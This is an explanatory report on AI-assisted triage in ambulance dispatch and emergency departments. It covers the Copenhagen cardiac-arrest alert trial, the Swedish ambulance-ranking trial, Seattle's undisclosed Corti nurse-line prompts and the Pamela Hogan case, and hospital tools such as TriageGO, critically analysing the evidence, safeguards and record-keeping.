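Suppose 20 deferred cases time out one evening and two of them are emergencies. Defaulting to low priority makes both emergencies wait, while defaulting to high priority gives 18 people a faster response than they need. If a miss is 28 times as bad as a false alarm, the low default does as much harm as 56 false alarms, compared with 18 for the high default. The argument for the high default is even stronger if the software deferred these cases because its estimates were uncertain.

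English ambulance rules include defaults for calls still waiting for a review or a call back. The South East Coast Ambulance Service's *FOI 231034 Training Slides* (2025) tell staff to send an available ambulance even if a Category 2 call is still awaiting review. NHS England's *AmbSYS specification* (2026) requires a Category 5 call, which would normally get a call back from a clinician, to default to the more urgent Category 3 if no clinician calls and an ambulance goes out.

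NHS England's 2023 rules for lower-priority calls about overdoses and suicide risk also require staff to send any ambulance that becomes free during the review (reproduced in SECAmb's *FOI 250126a 999 overdose and suicidal ideation calls November 2023*, 2025). If no review has taken place within 30 minutes, the dispatch system must display a warning. A warning is weaker protection than a default action because it depends on someone being free to respond.

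Moving every timed-out case to the top of the queue by default may delay a patient whose emergency is already certain, because reviewers fall behind when the service is busy and ambulances are scarcest. A service can limit this risk by reviewing the riskiest cases first, raising timed-out cases by only one level, and calling in more reviewers before the time limit passes. The limit also has to suit the suspected condition. Ten minutes may be acceptable for a possible infection, but a possible cardiac arrest can't wait for a review, so the software should alert the dispatcher immediately.

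## Alerting and ranking in the ambulance dispatch centre

Two randomized trials have tested AI in working ambulance dispatch centres. In Copenhagen, the cardiac arrest model described earlier analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers. The alerts brought no clear benefit, even though the model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did. In central Sweden, software ranked patients waiting for an ambulance, which brought a small improvement at the edge of statistical significance.

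### How the listening system works

The company Corti, whose software Seattle has also used, built the Copenhagen system. It works in three steps.

1. A speech-recognition model turns the sound of the call into text while the caller is still talking.
2. A second model reads everything said so far and updates the estimated probability of a cardiac arrest every second.
3. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. A copy of the trial's registration, MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, gives the wording as "Suspect cardiac arrest".

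Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed. The dispatcher asks whether she is conscious, he says no, and the model's estimate of the likelihood of cardiac arrest rises. When he adds that her lips are blue, the alert appears. These two signs come from *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment carried out jointly with the researchers who ran the system. The model analyses both sides of the conversation, so its estimate depends partly on the dispatcher. It has less information if nobody asks about consciousness, and it can overestimate the risk when a worried dispatcher's questions make an ordinary call resemble a cardiac arrest.

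The model ignores background sounds, including gasping, which is a strong sign of cardiac arrest that callers often mistake for normal breathing. The developers restricted it to words because an earlier version designed to detect gasping also reacted to passing buses and scraping chairs. They also trained it only on Danish, while some dispatchers can manage in English or German. The model missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect.

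The system never indicates to a dispatcher that a call is not a cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that it also gives no reasons for its alerts.

The early results were promising. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests. It recognised 84.1% of the arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 72.5% in a median of 54 seconds for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It recognised 117 of the 253 arrests the dispatchers had missed, and missed only 10 that they had recognised. Both did badly on the 44 arrests in which the caller couldn't reach the patient, with the model recognising 19 and the dispatchers 11.

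### The Copenhagen trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg and colleagues randomized individual calls rather than patients or dispatchers, and only those calls that the model flagged as possible cardiac arrests. The dispatcher saw the alert in half of these calls, while in the other half the computer only recorded when it would have appeared.

The centre had about 65 dispatchers, all nurses or paramedics, and the same people handled both kinds of call. The lead researcher introduced the system at one-hour staff meetings, and a pilot month followed in which no alerts were hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

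| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received during the trial | 226,130 |
| Processed by the model | 169,049 |
| Flagged as suspected arrests | 5,847 |
| Randomized | 5,242 |
| Excluded because there was no confirmed arrest | 4,283 |
| Excluded for other reasons | 305 |
| Analysed | 654 |

The trial excluded seven in eight calls after randomization, most of them because it compared how often dispatchers recognised real arrests, which the researchers could identify only afterwards, from a national registry. The other 305 exclusions included repeat calls, calls from the police and cases where someone had started chest compressions before ringing. An alert can't change whether the patient's heart had already stopped, so the exclusions probably did little to bias the comparison. However, the main result leaves out any problems caused by false alerts.

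| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For recognition, p was 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to about 7 points better. If the observed difference was real, the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses. The trial did not show a benefit, but its results are compatible with a worthwhile one.

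Overloaded servers also left a quarter of calls unprocessed. If arrests were equally common in those calls, the system caught only about 64% of all arrests during the trial, not 85.0%. Dispatchers could not tell whether the model was running on a given call. A blank screen could mean that the model had found nothing suspicious, that the trial was hiding an alert, or that the server was down.

The trial did not test whether alerts saved lives. According to Zicari and colleagues, its leaders said testing that would have taken several centres or about eight years. The service put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, shortly before the trial's results were published.

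### Why a better detector did not help

The model and the dispatchers mostly caught the same cardiac arrests. The trial analysed only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert. Acting on every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, because that was roughly the gap between the model and the dispatchers across all arrests in the earlier study.

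Individual dispatchers rarely saw a useful alert. About 2,580 alerts appeared on screen in 16 months, or 40 per dispatcher, and about seven of those 40 were for real arrests. Judging by the calls with hidden alerts, the dispatcher would have missed fewer than one of the seven without the alerts. Only about one alert in 85 was both correct and needed, so dispatchers had little chance to learn that the alerts were worth following.

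The overlap doesn't explain why dispatchers were no faster. When they recognised an arrest, they did so an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. They barely used the head start. Zicari and colleagues cite research in which the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so saving 20 seconds would be worthwhile.

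Dispatchers may have spent some of those seconds checking alerts. Zicari and colleagues say dispatchers were told to respond to an alert by asking again about consciousness and breathing, which differs from the instructions described in the published trial. Asking again would be sensible when four alerts in five are false, but it takes time.

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts, and say they should have provided more training. Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may have distrusted the system, or that the alert, which dispatchers had helped to design, was too easy to overlook. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

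The alerts may also have improved dispatchers' work on calls where they were hidden. Because every dispatcher handled calls with visible and hidden alerts, they could learn from the visible ones and recognise later arrests unaided, which would make the alerts look less useful than they were. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had missed 15% of the arrests the model flagged, compared with 9.5% of flagged arrests with hidden alerts in the trial. Learning from the alerts could explain the drop, but dispatchers may have improved over the four years for other reasons.

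Across both halves of the trial, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests, but they gave no compression instructions in at least 186 others that they did recognise. Some of these callers presumably couldn't reach the patient or already knew what to do. An alert that only names the condition did not help the rest.

### Ranking patients for one free ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes MADLAD, a Swedish trial of software at two dispatch centres serving about 500,000 people. Nurses answer the calls and set priorities, and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The centres usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the most urgent calls, so the patients who wait are mostly low-priority. When two of them are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher has to choose which patient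 gets it.

The two low-priority levels do little to separate patients by risk. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Uppsala, the larger of the two centres, 4.7% of patients in the upper level needed intensive care or died in hospital, compared with 4.4% in the lower level.

In the trial, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button, and the computer randomly chose whether to show the model's top-ranked patient. In half of the situations, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score, red if the model was confident in the ranking and orange if it was not. In the other half, the computer stored the scores without showing them. Before deciding, the dispatcher in both groups spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls. Dispatchers were told to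 leave out situations where another factor would determine the choice, such as one patient lying outdoors in the cold.

The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by those before it. Its 2,367 inputs are mostly words from the nurses' notes and answers to their standard questions, along with details such as the patient's age and the time of the call. It does not use audio from the calls. It predicts four outcomes and combines the predictions with weights of 4:2:1:1.

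Suppose the 68-year-old woman with the cough is waiting at the same time as a man who has probably broken his hip. The percentages below are invented and the arithmetic is simplified.

| Predicted outcome | Weight | Woman with cough | Man with hip injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness when the crew arrives | 4 | 30% | 10% |
| Journey to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 | 10% | 5% |
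| Treatment by the crew, or advance warning to the hospital | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| Hospital admission within 72 hours, or death within 30 days | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| **Weighted average** | | **35%** | **29%** |

The woman gets the mark, but with equal weights the man would get it, by 50% to 45%, because he is more likely to need treatment and a hospital bed. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about what makes a patient urgent, much as an alarm threshold does.

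Spangler and colleagues chose the weights to make the score behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which they also used to judge the trial. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later gave the highest NEWS, or if the scores were tied. The weights bring the model closer to this standard, though they argue that it is fair because they did not train the model to predict NEWS. NEWS also ignores pain, so a dispatcher who sent the ambulance to the man because he was in agony would probably be marked wrong.

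### What the marks changed

The analysis covers 1,245 situations. Choosing a patient at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers without the marks were correct in 62.5% of situations and those with them in 68.3%, which is about one more correct choice in every 17 situations. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 (p = 0.047).

This result is fragile because some vital signs were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates that involve chance. They warn that rerunning this step with a different random seed can change whether the result is statistically significant. The result was similar when they judged decisions by the four outcomes instead of NEWS (69.6% against 63.0%), but that comparison was also close to the threshold for significance.

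Seeing the marks made dispatchers more likely to send the ambulance to the model's first choice. They did so in 80.9% of situations when the marks were visible, compared with 54.0% when they weren't. Spangler and colleagues estimate that 72.2% of decisions would have been correct if dispatchers had always followed the model, with an odds ratio of 1.56. By this measure, overruling the model led to worse decisions on balance, although some decisions to overrule it may still have been right for reasons that NEWS doesn't capture.

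Dispatchers followed red and orange marks almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%), even though the model's first choice was correct 78.5% of the time when the mark was red and 67.4% when it was orange. The researchers estimated that dispatchers would have been correct 71.8% of the time if they had followed every red mark and made their own choice in the orange cases. This is almost as often as if they had followed every mark. A service could therefore leave the uncertain, orange cases to people and lose very little accuracy.

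Dispatchers also decided faster with the marks, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it doesn't show whether dispatchers worked more efficiently or just discussed the patients less. Across all patients, including those not chosen first, the median wait was 45 minutes in both groups.

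Dispatchers may have tried to get around the randomization. Before exclusions, 969 situations had been assigned to the group with marks and 876 to the group without, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The software gave an identical set of patients the same assignment each time, but a dispatcher who got no mark could add another patient and possibly get a new assignment. The researchers removed the cases they could identify, and the patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex. Even so, Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias, and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

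### An early stop and two retrainings

Spangler and colleagues had planned to analyse about 1,500 situations, but stopped in December 2024 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a deadline does not tend to exaggerate the benefit, as stopping because the results look good does, so the main drawback was lower precision. Most of the shortfall came from 250 situations that the researchers had to drop, in which a patient, informed by post afterwards, declined to take part.

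The trial lasted nearly four years, long enough that the model's performance might drift as nurses changed how they wrote notes or different kinds of patient started to call. The researchers froze the model at the start, and a monitoring committee checked how closely its risk scores matched the patients' later NEWS values, without looking at which group each patient was in. Early in the trial, the committee suspected the model was getting worse. The researchers retrained it on newer data in December 2021, and again in June 2024 when the second centre joined.

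They found no steady decline in accuracy in the months after each update. This is reassuring about a model that is monitored and retrained, but it doesn't show that the original version would have stayed accurate for four years. The check was possible because an ambulance crew or hospital eventually measured nearly every patient's vital signs. A service that used software to turn callers away would not have those measurements for the people it turned away.

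### Why the two trials came out differently

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's task | Recognise a cardiac arrest | Choose who gets the next ambulance |
| When the advice appears | During the call, unrequested | When the dispatcher presses a button |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Correct if dispatchers always followed it | 100% | 72.2% |

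The Copenhagen figure in the last row is 100% only because the trial analysed arrests that the model had already caught.

The results may differ less than they seem. The gains were 2.6 and 5.8 percentage points, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. One p-value fell just under 0.05 and the other did not, which is weak evidence that one approach works and the other fails.

If the difference is real, it comes mainly from how far the dispatchers acted on the advice. Following it every time would have gained 9.7 points in Sweden and 9.5 in Copenhagen, but the Swedish dispatchers achieved about 60% of the possible gain and the Copenhagen dispatchers about 27%. The Swedish dispatchers' much lower starting point explains little of the difference, because their model was far from perfect and this limited how much they could gain.

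The most likely reason is that following the advice committed dispatchers to less in Sweden than in Copenhagen. In Sweden an ambulance was about to leave anyway, and the mark affected only where it went. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant sending a physician's vehicle and perhaps telling a frightened caller to start compressions, in response to a warning that was usually wrong. The Swedish dispatchers had also asked for the advice and had a minute or two to discuss it, while those in Copenhagen received it in the middle of a conversation.

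Spangler and colleagues emphasise trust, and the imbalance between their groups suggests that dispatchers wanted the marks. But trust alone is not enough, since the dispatchers relied on the orange marks as readily as on the more accurate red ones. Separating these explanations would take a trial that changed one feature at a time within a single centre, such as by showing some dispatchers only the alerts the model was most confident about.

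### The rest of the evidence

There is little other evidence from live dispatch. These two were the only randomized trials among the 18 studies in the September 2026 review by Lee and colleagues, all published since January 2021. None of the 11 model-development studies checked calibration or did external validation, which means testing the model on independent data, such as calls from another service. Lee and colleagues rate all 11 as having a high risk of bias.

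Even on their own data, these models did not always beat people. A Taiwanese model for spotting severe road injuries was correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. A model in Singapore was more accurate than call-centre specialists overall (60.8% against 47.6%) and cut overtriage from 45.7% to 31.1%, but raised undertriage from 6.7% to 8.1%.

Two more of the 18 studies examined cardiac arrest software already in use. One, a follow-up to the Copenhagen trial, found that the calls the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Human dispatchers struggle with some of the same calls.

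The review left out preprints and conference papers, where much AI research first appears, so it probably missed some recent work. Only two of its studies relied mainly on large language models, and neither involved real callers. One compared a model's choice of the most urgent ambulance request with paramedics' choices, and the other used models to simulate conversations between callers and dispatchers. Both studies used models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, which is now well behind the best available.

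## Diverting emergency callers to a nurse line: the Seattle case

Corti, the company behind the Copenhagen alerts, also supplies software to the Seattle Fire Department, which answers the city's medical 911 calls. The Copenhagen software warned dispatchers that a call might be more serious than it sounded, whereas the Seattle software prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance. If a dispatcher follows a wrong prompt, the caller is undertriaged. The department used these prompts for two and a half years before the public learned of them, and nobody has yet published what happened to the callers.

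### From finished calls to live ones

The Seattle Times revealed the system in June 2026. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, traces it to 2019, when the department signed an agreement giving Corti access to real calls to train its software. According to Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, the department at first used the AI only to check finished calls, because it could cover far more of them than human reviewers. Corti's chief executive, however, wrote that AI had provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019.

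Also in 2019, a technology officer in the city government sent the department a memo warning of bias related to accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended several safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere" (The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026)). Her concern about accents was reasonable, given the Copenhagen model's trouble with dialects and foreign languages. When that model misheard a caller, it gave no alert, but a similar error in Seattle could produce a prompt to divert someone who needs an ambulance.

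### A nurse line without time limits

Seattle's low-level medical calls rose by 44% between 2017 and 2021. Its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), was short of staff and often late. The city required AMR to reach more urgent patients within 11½ minutes and less urgent ones within an hour, at least 90% of the time. Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle’s 911 call triage under scrutiny* that in 2021 the city charged AMR almost $1.4 million in penalties for delays.

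The nurse line opened in February 2022. AMR's parent company runs it from a call centre near Dallas at almost no charge to the city. The nurses can advise self-care, arrange an online appointment with a doctor, send the patient to a clinic or hospital by Uber, or order an AMR ambulance. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year.

That year the department also changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet a time standard or appear in AMR's monthly reports. City officials and AMR argue that this lets ambulances reach critical patients before stable ones. But AMR can also no longer be fined for reaching a caller late if a dispatcher transferred that caller to the nurses.

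Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026) reports about 7,400 transfers in 2024. AMR's percentages give these approximate numbers.

| Result of the transfer, 2024 | Share | Callers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance to an emergency department | 59% | 4,400 |
| Ride-share car to an emergency department | 14% | 1,000 |
| No hospital visit | 27% | 2,000 |

The nurse judged that most of these callers still needed an ambulance. For them, the transfer added a second assessment and removed the time limit. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, said he had hoped to send more patients elsewhere, but it was hard to find places that could see them.

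### Pamela Hogan's ten-hour wait

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old with rheumatoid arthritis, called 911 at 4:18 p.m. on 8 April 2022. Her knees hurt so much that she could not get out of bed. The dispatcher transferred her to a nurse. The nurse did not ask about her medical history, recommended care within four hours, and ordered an ambulance.

Hogan called 911 four more times that evening. On her fourth call overall, she said she had congestive heart failure and asked whether that would move her up the queue. "We're not going to play that game," the dispatcher replied. At 8:28 p.m. she heard that the ambulance would take another 60 to 90 minutes. A crew went to her building at about 2:30 a.m., but she did not answer her phone and they left. By then, AMR ambulances had reached three dozen patients who had called after her and had not gone through the nurse line.

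Her body was found in her bedroom six weeks later. The medical examiner listed heart disease as the probable cause and 9 April as the date of death, but someone called a clinic and her bank from her phone on 10 April, so it is unclear whether the wait killed her. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in summer 2026.

The live AI prompts did not begin until 20 months after Hogan's calls, so her case is not an example of an AI error. Some later accounts confuse the two, including an AI-generated summary on the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) page, which links the AI to a wrongful death lawsuit. The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026) gives the correct order of events.

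Her case does show a gap in tracking. The contract allowed a ten-hour wait, and the city can't tell whether hers was unusual because it had stopped collecting these waiting times. In December 2023, the AI prompts began sending more people into the same unmonitored queue.

### What the prompts changed

Corti's software now analyses every medical 911 call and shows the dispatcher a message when it identifies a candidate for the nurse line. Fire chief Harold Scoggins says the software responds to the caller's words, pace and tone. Dispatchers can ignore the message without penalty.

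In a Corti press release (2024), Sayre credited the prompts with "over 50 percent more referrals" to nurses. In May 2026, a department spokesperson corrected the increase to 32%. Neither figure came with an explanation of how the department calculated it, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from other changes, such as a rise in calls.

If the 32% applies to 2024 as a whole, about 1,800 of that year's 7,400 transfers were additional. At the rates in the table, about 1,060 of those callers would have waited for an ambulance with no time limit. But the total was still below the 8,000 to 10,000 that the department had planned for in 2022, so the prompts may partly have corrected underuse of the service.

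The Next Web is wrong to infer from the 32% increase that dispatchers follow the AI more often than not, because the increase doesn't show how many prompts there were. If the 1,800 extra transfers came from 2,000 prompts about callers whom dispatchers would otherwise have kept, dispatchers would have followed 90% of those prompts. If there were 10,000 such prompts, they would have followed only 18%.

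The department said it wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, since some used it much more than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that the prompts had not achieved this. Transfers can rise overall without dispatchers becoming more consistent. If one dispatcher transfers 6% of callers and another 12%, and both increase their transfers by 32%, the gap between them grows from 6 percentage points to about 8.

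At the same symposium, Sayre said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for higher-acuity calls. In May 2026, however, the department had no measures to share on whether the AI had improved outcomes for callers. It pays Corti about $260,000 a year in total, but could not provide a detailed account of that spending. In September, officials told the city council that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. The university appears to have published no results as of early December 2026.

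### Does the surveillance ordinance apply?

The city did not tell callers about the AI or review it under its surveillance ordinance, which requires council approval for certain technologies. According to The Next Web, the department's reasons are that Corti does not store the audio or identify callers. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the 2019 agreement, under which Corti trained its software on real calls, unless the arrangement has changed or Corti keeps something other than the audio.

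The ordinance covers technology whose main purpose is to observe or analyse what identifiable people do, in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, racial equity or social justice. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) shows that the city classified the fire department's new drones as surveillance technology, even though the department will not record their video or use it to identify anyone. The department gives nearly the same two reasons for exempting Corti.

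Callers to 911 choose to speak to the department, whereas a drone can film people who never asked for help. The ordinance also excludes data that people provide "knowingly and voluntarily". But callers did not know about the AI, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that people call 911 because they have to. The case for a review seems stronger than the case against it, though a council or court could disagree.

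The department has been more open about another Corti product, which helps paramedics write notes. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) requires crews to tell patients about the software, lets patients refuse it, and has staff check the text before copying it into the medical record. This tool probably poses less immediate danger than one that influences whether an ambulance comes. The city could have published an assessment of the 911 prompts without delaying any calls, even though a dispatcher can't spend long explaining software to someone who may be having a heart attack.

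### The case for the prompts and the case against

The department mainly argues that it has a limited number of units. "We only have so many units to go out the door," Scoggins told the council's public safety committee, Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. The department and Corti stress that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's own protocols. Nurses can send a caller back for an immediate response, though AMR says this is rare.

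Critics accept that nurse lines can help. They object mostly to the secrecy, the untracked waits and the lack of evidence that callers are safe. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it was unclear whether the system was good or bad. After the 2019 memo became public in November, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete.

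The dispatcher's final say is a safeguard because he is talking to the caller. But he rarely learns what happened to the people he transferred, so after months of hearing nothing bad, he could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the prompts are reliable. The prompts only encourage transfers. The department could also test a warning that appears when a dispatcher is about to transfer someone who has described signs of an emergency.

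Scarcity means some patients must wait, but it is also a reason to measure how long they wait. If diversion safely frees ambulances, the records would support the department's case.

### Records that would reveal a wrong diversion

A reviewer needs five records to find a caller whom the AI helped to divert wrongly. Hogan's case shows what most of these records can reveal.

| Record | What it adds | Hogan's case |
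|---|---|---|
| AI prompt | Whether the software suggested the transfer | None, as live prompts had not begun |
| Dispatcher's choice | Whether he followed the prompt, ignored it or acted without one | Transferred on the first call |
| Wait | Time from the first 911 call to the ambulance's arrival | About 10 hours |
| Repeat calls | Whether the patient got worse or gave new information | Four, one mentioning heart failure |
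| Outcome | Whether the patient had an emergency | No hospital visit; later found dead |

Reviewers need more than one record to identify a triage error, because a long wait may do no harm and a patient may die despite a fast response. Without a record of the prompt, they also can't tell whether the software was involved or the dispatcher and nurse made the mistake themselves.

Prompts that dispatchers ignored would be especially useful, because if an ambulance was sent, its crew examined the caller. The department can therefore find out how many of these callers had an emergency when the AI had suggested the nurse line. The figure would probably overstate the danger among callers who were transferred, because dispatchers presumably ignored prompts when something sounded wrong. But a high figure would be a warning, and the department could get it without putting anyone at extra risk.

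Repeat calls are the quickest signal of a possible triage error. Patients can't call the nurse line directly with an update, so they have to redial 911. Experts told Beekman that dispatchers should reassess patients each time they call. The dispatch system could flag any second call from someone already transferred. In Hogan's case, it would have done so after eight minutes.

Outcomes are the hardest to collect, but Seattle already has some of the tools. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) describes a system, built with the fire department and the University of Washington, that automatically links 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes. It is unclear whether the system includes people transferred to the nurse line. AMR, the fire department and the city's hospitals also use the same medical records software. A review based on ambulance records would still miss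 the 1,000 or so people a year who travel by ride-share, and one based on hospital records would miss the 2,000 who don't go to hospital. Such a review would also have missed Hogan, whom AMR logged as "patient not found", so it has to check death records too.

The department could use these records to find individual mistakes, but it would need a comparison group to measure the effect of the prompts. It could hide a random half of the prompts, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts, and compare transfers, waits and outcomes between calls where the prompt was shown and calls where it was hidden.

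### Keeping nurse-ordered ambulances on the clock

Beekman reports that some other US cities with nurse lines track the ambulances that nurses order and hold them to time standards. He doesn't give their waiting times, so the effect of the standards is unclear. Matt Zavadsky, who helped start a nurse line in Fort Worth, told him that a city unwilling to accept ten-hour waits needs a contract that prevents them. Seattle's contract did this before 2022.

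The English ambulance rules described earlier make some calls more urgent by default if a clinician does not ring back in time. A similar rule in Seattle could have raised Hogan's priority when the nurse's four-hour limit expired, around the time of her last call.

Scoggins told the council that tracking these waits is up to AMR because the calls are "now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged the department does not track them. Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards. But the city signed a new five-year contract with AMR in September 2025 that kept the exemption, and changing the contract before it expires requires the company's agreement. Asked about this after the hearing, Scoggins said, "We haven't asked that question. We can ask that question."

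## Sorting patients in the emergency department and the hospital

Hospitals use AI for three main kinds of triage: recommending an acuity level on arrival, warning that a patient may be deteriorating, and moving urgent scans up the reading queue. Hospital patients are much easier to track than the callers diverted in Seattle, many of whom are lost to follow-up. If software underrates a patient's urgency, a nurse, doctor or radiologist will usually see the patient or the scan later, so the harm depends largely on the length of the delay.

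### Recommending a level at the door

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes TriageGO, which proposes a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) within seconds. The tool uses information that nurses already record when a patient arrives.

1. The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and way of arriving to estimate three risks. These are critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital.
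2. If the risk of critical illness or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2.
3. Otherwise, the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.
4. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation in words, and then chooses a level.

TriageGO assigns the lower three levels by the chance of admission instead of the resource count used in the ordinary ESI rules. The 68-year-old woman with the cough would probably get level 3, unless her estimated risk of critical illness was high enough for level 2.

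The main study, by Taylor and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2025), compared the 180 days before and after three emergency departments in one US health system started using TriageGO. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
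| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses also got better at recognising patients who went on to need critical care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. They did so while putting a smaller share of patients at levels 1 and 2, so the gain didn't come from overtriaging more people.

The shorter stays probably came from moving patients from level 3, where they wait for a bed, to the fast-track area. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the software.

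The study had no comparison group of departments working without the software over the same months, so other changes could explain some of the improvement. Because it compared the 180 days before each start date with the 180 days after, seasonal differences in patients could also have affected the results. The staggered start dates reduce this problem but don't remove it. The researchers did not establish whether better triage led to better health after patients left the department.

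Nurses who usually agreed with TriageGO generally did better than the software alone, while those who often disagreed with it did worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have been better nurses, who could tell when the advice was right. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that in a study at six Mount Sinai departments in New York, a model predicted 70.8% of hospital admissions, compared with 64.8% for triage nurses, and that adding the nurses' predictions did not improve on the model. The study tested only predictions of admission, so nurses may still be better at noticing who can't safely wait.

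Several of the researchers have a financial stake in TriageGO. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer. The university is entitled to royalties, as are Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote the 2025 study. Levin and Hinson also work for a subsidiary of Radiometer's parent company, Danaher, and Andrew Taylor has research funding from another subsidiary.

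Danaher also funded the paper by Levin and colleagues. The paper estimates that the three departments took in $15.4 million more in the later period, mainly because they saw more patients. About $12.6 million of that was extra margin if most of a hospital's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. A hospital may therefore have a financial reason to buy the software even if it doesn't make triage safer.

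### The Istanbul mortality claim

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared Infermedica, which asks about symptoms and recommends an urgency category, with ESI and the Manchester Triage System at a busy public hospital in Istanbul. Each group had 6,000 patients. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and the average wait was 15 minutes instead of 35.

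The design doesn't support the mortality result. The paper calls the study both randomized and observational. The study excluded people who visited more than once during the study period. Nobody could have known this when a patient first arrived, so at least part of the selection must have happened afterwards. An ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, on the basis that it used routine data and involved nothing beyond standard care. Yet the paper says nurses received 24 hours of training and then used three different triage systems.

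The groups also differed in how ill the patients were.

| Patient's condition | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 59.3% | 49.5% | 40.6% |
| Moderate | 30.8% | 40.3% | 39.4% |
| Poor | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

Boğa says these categories were based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, with the same definitions for all three groups. If so, the Manchester group had twice as many gravely ill patients, which could explain its higher mortality, but randomly assigning 6,000 patients to each group would almost never produce such a gap. If the categories instead reflect the ratings patients received under each triage system, they can't show whether the groups were equally ill initially. The study was also supposed to exclude patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment, but the "poor" category describes almost exactly those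 patients.

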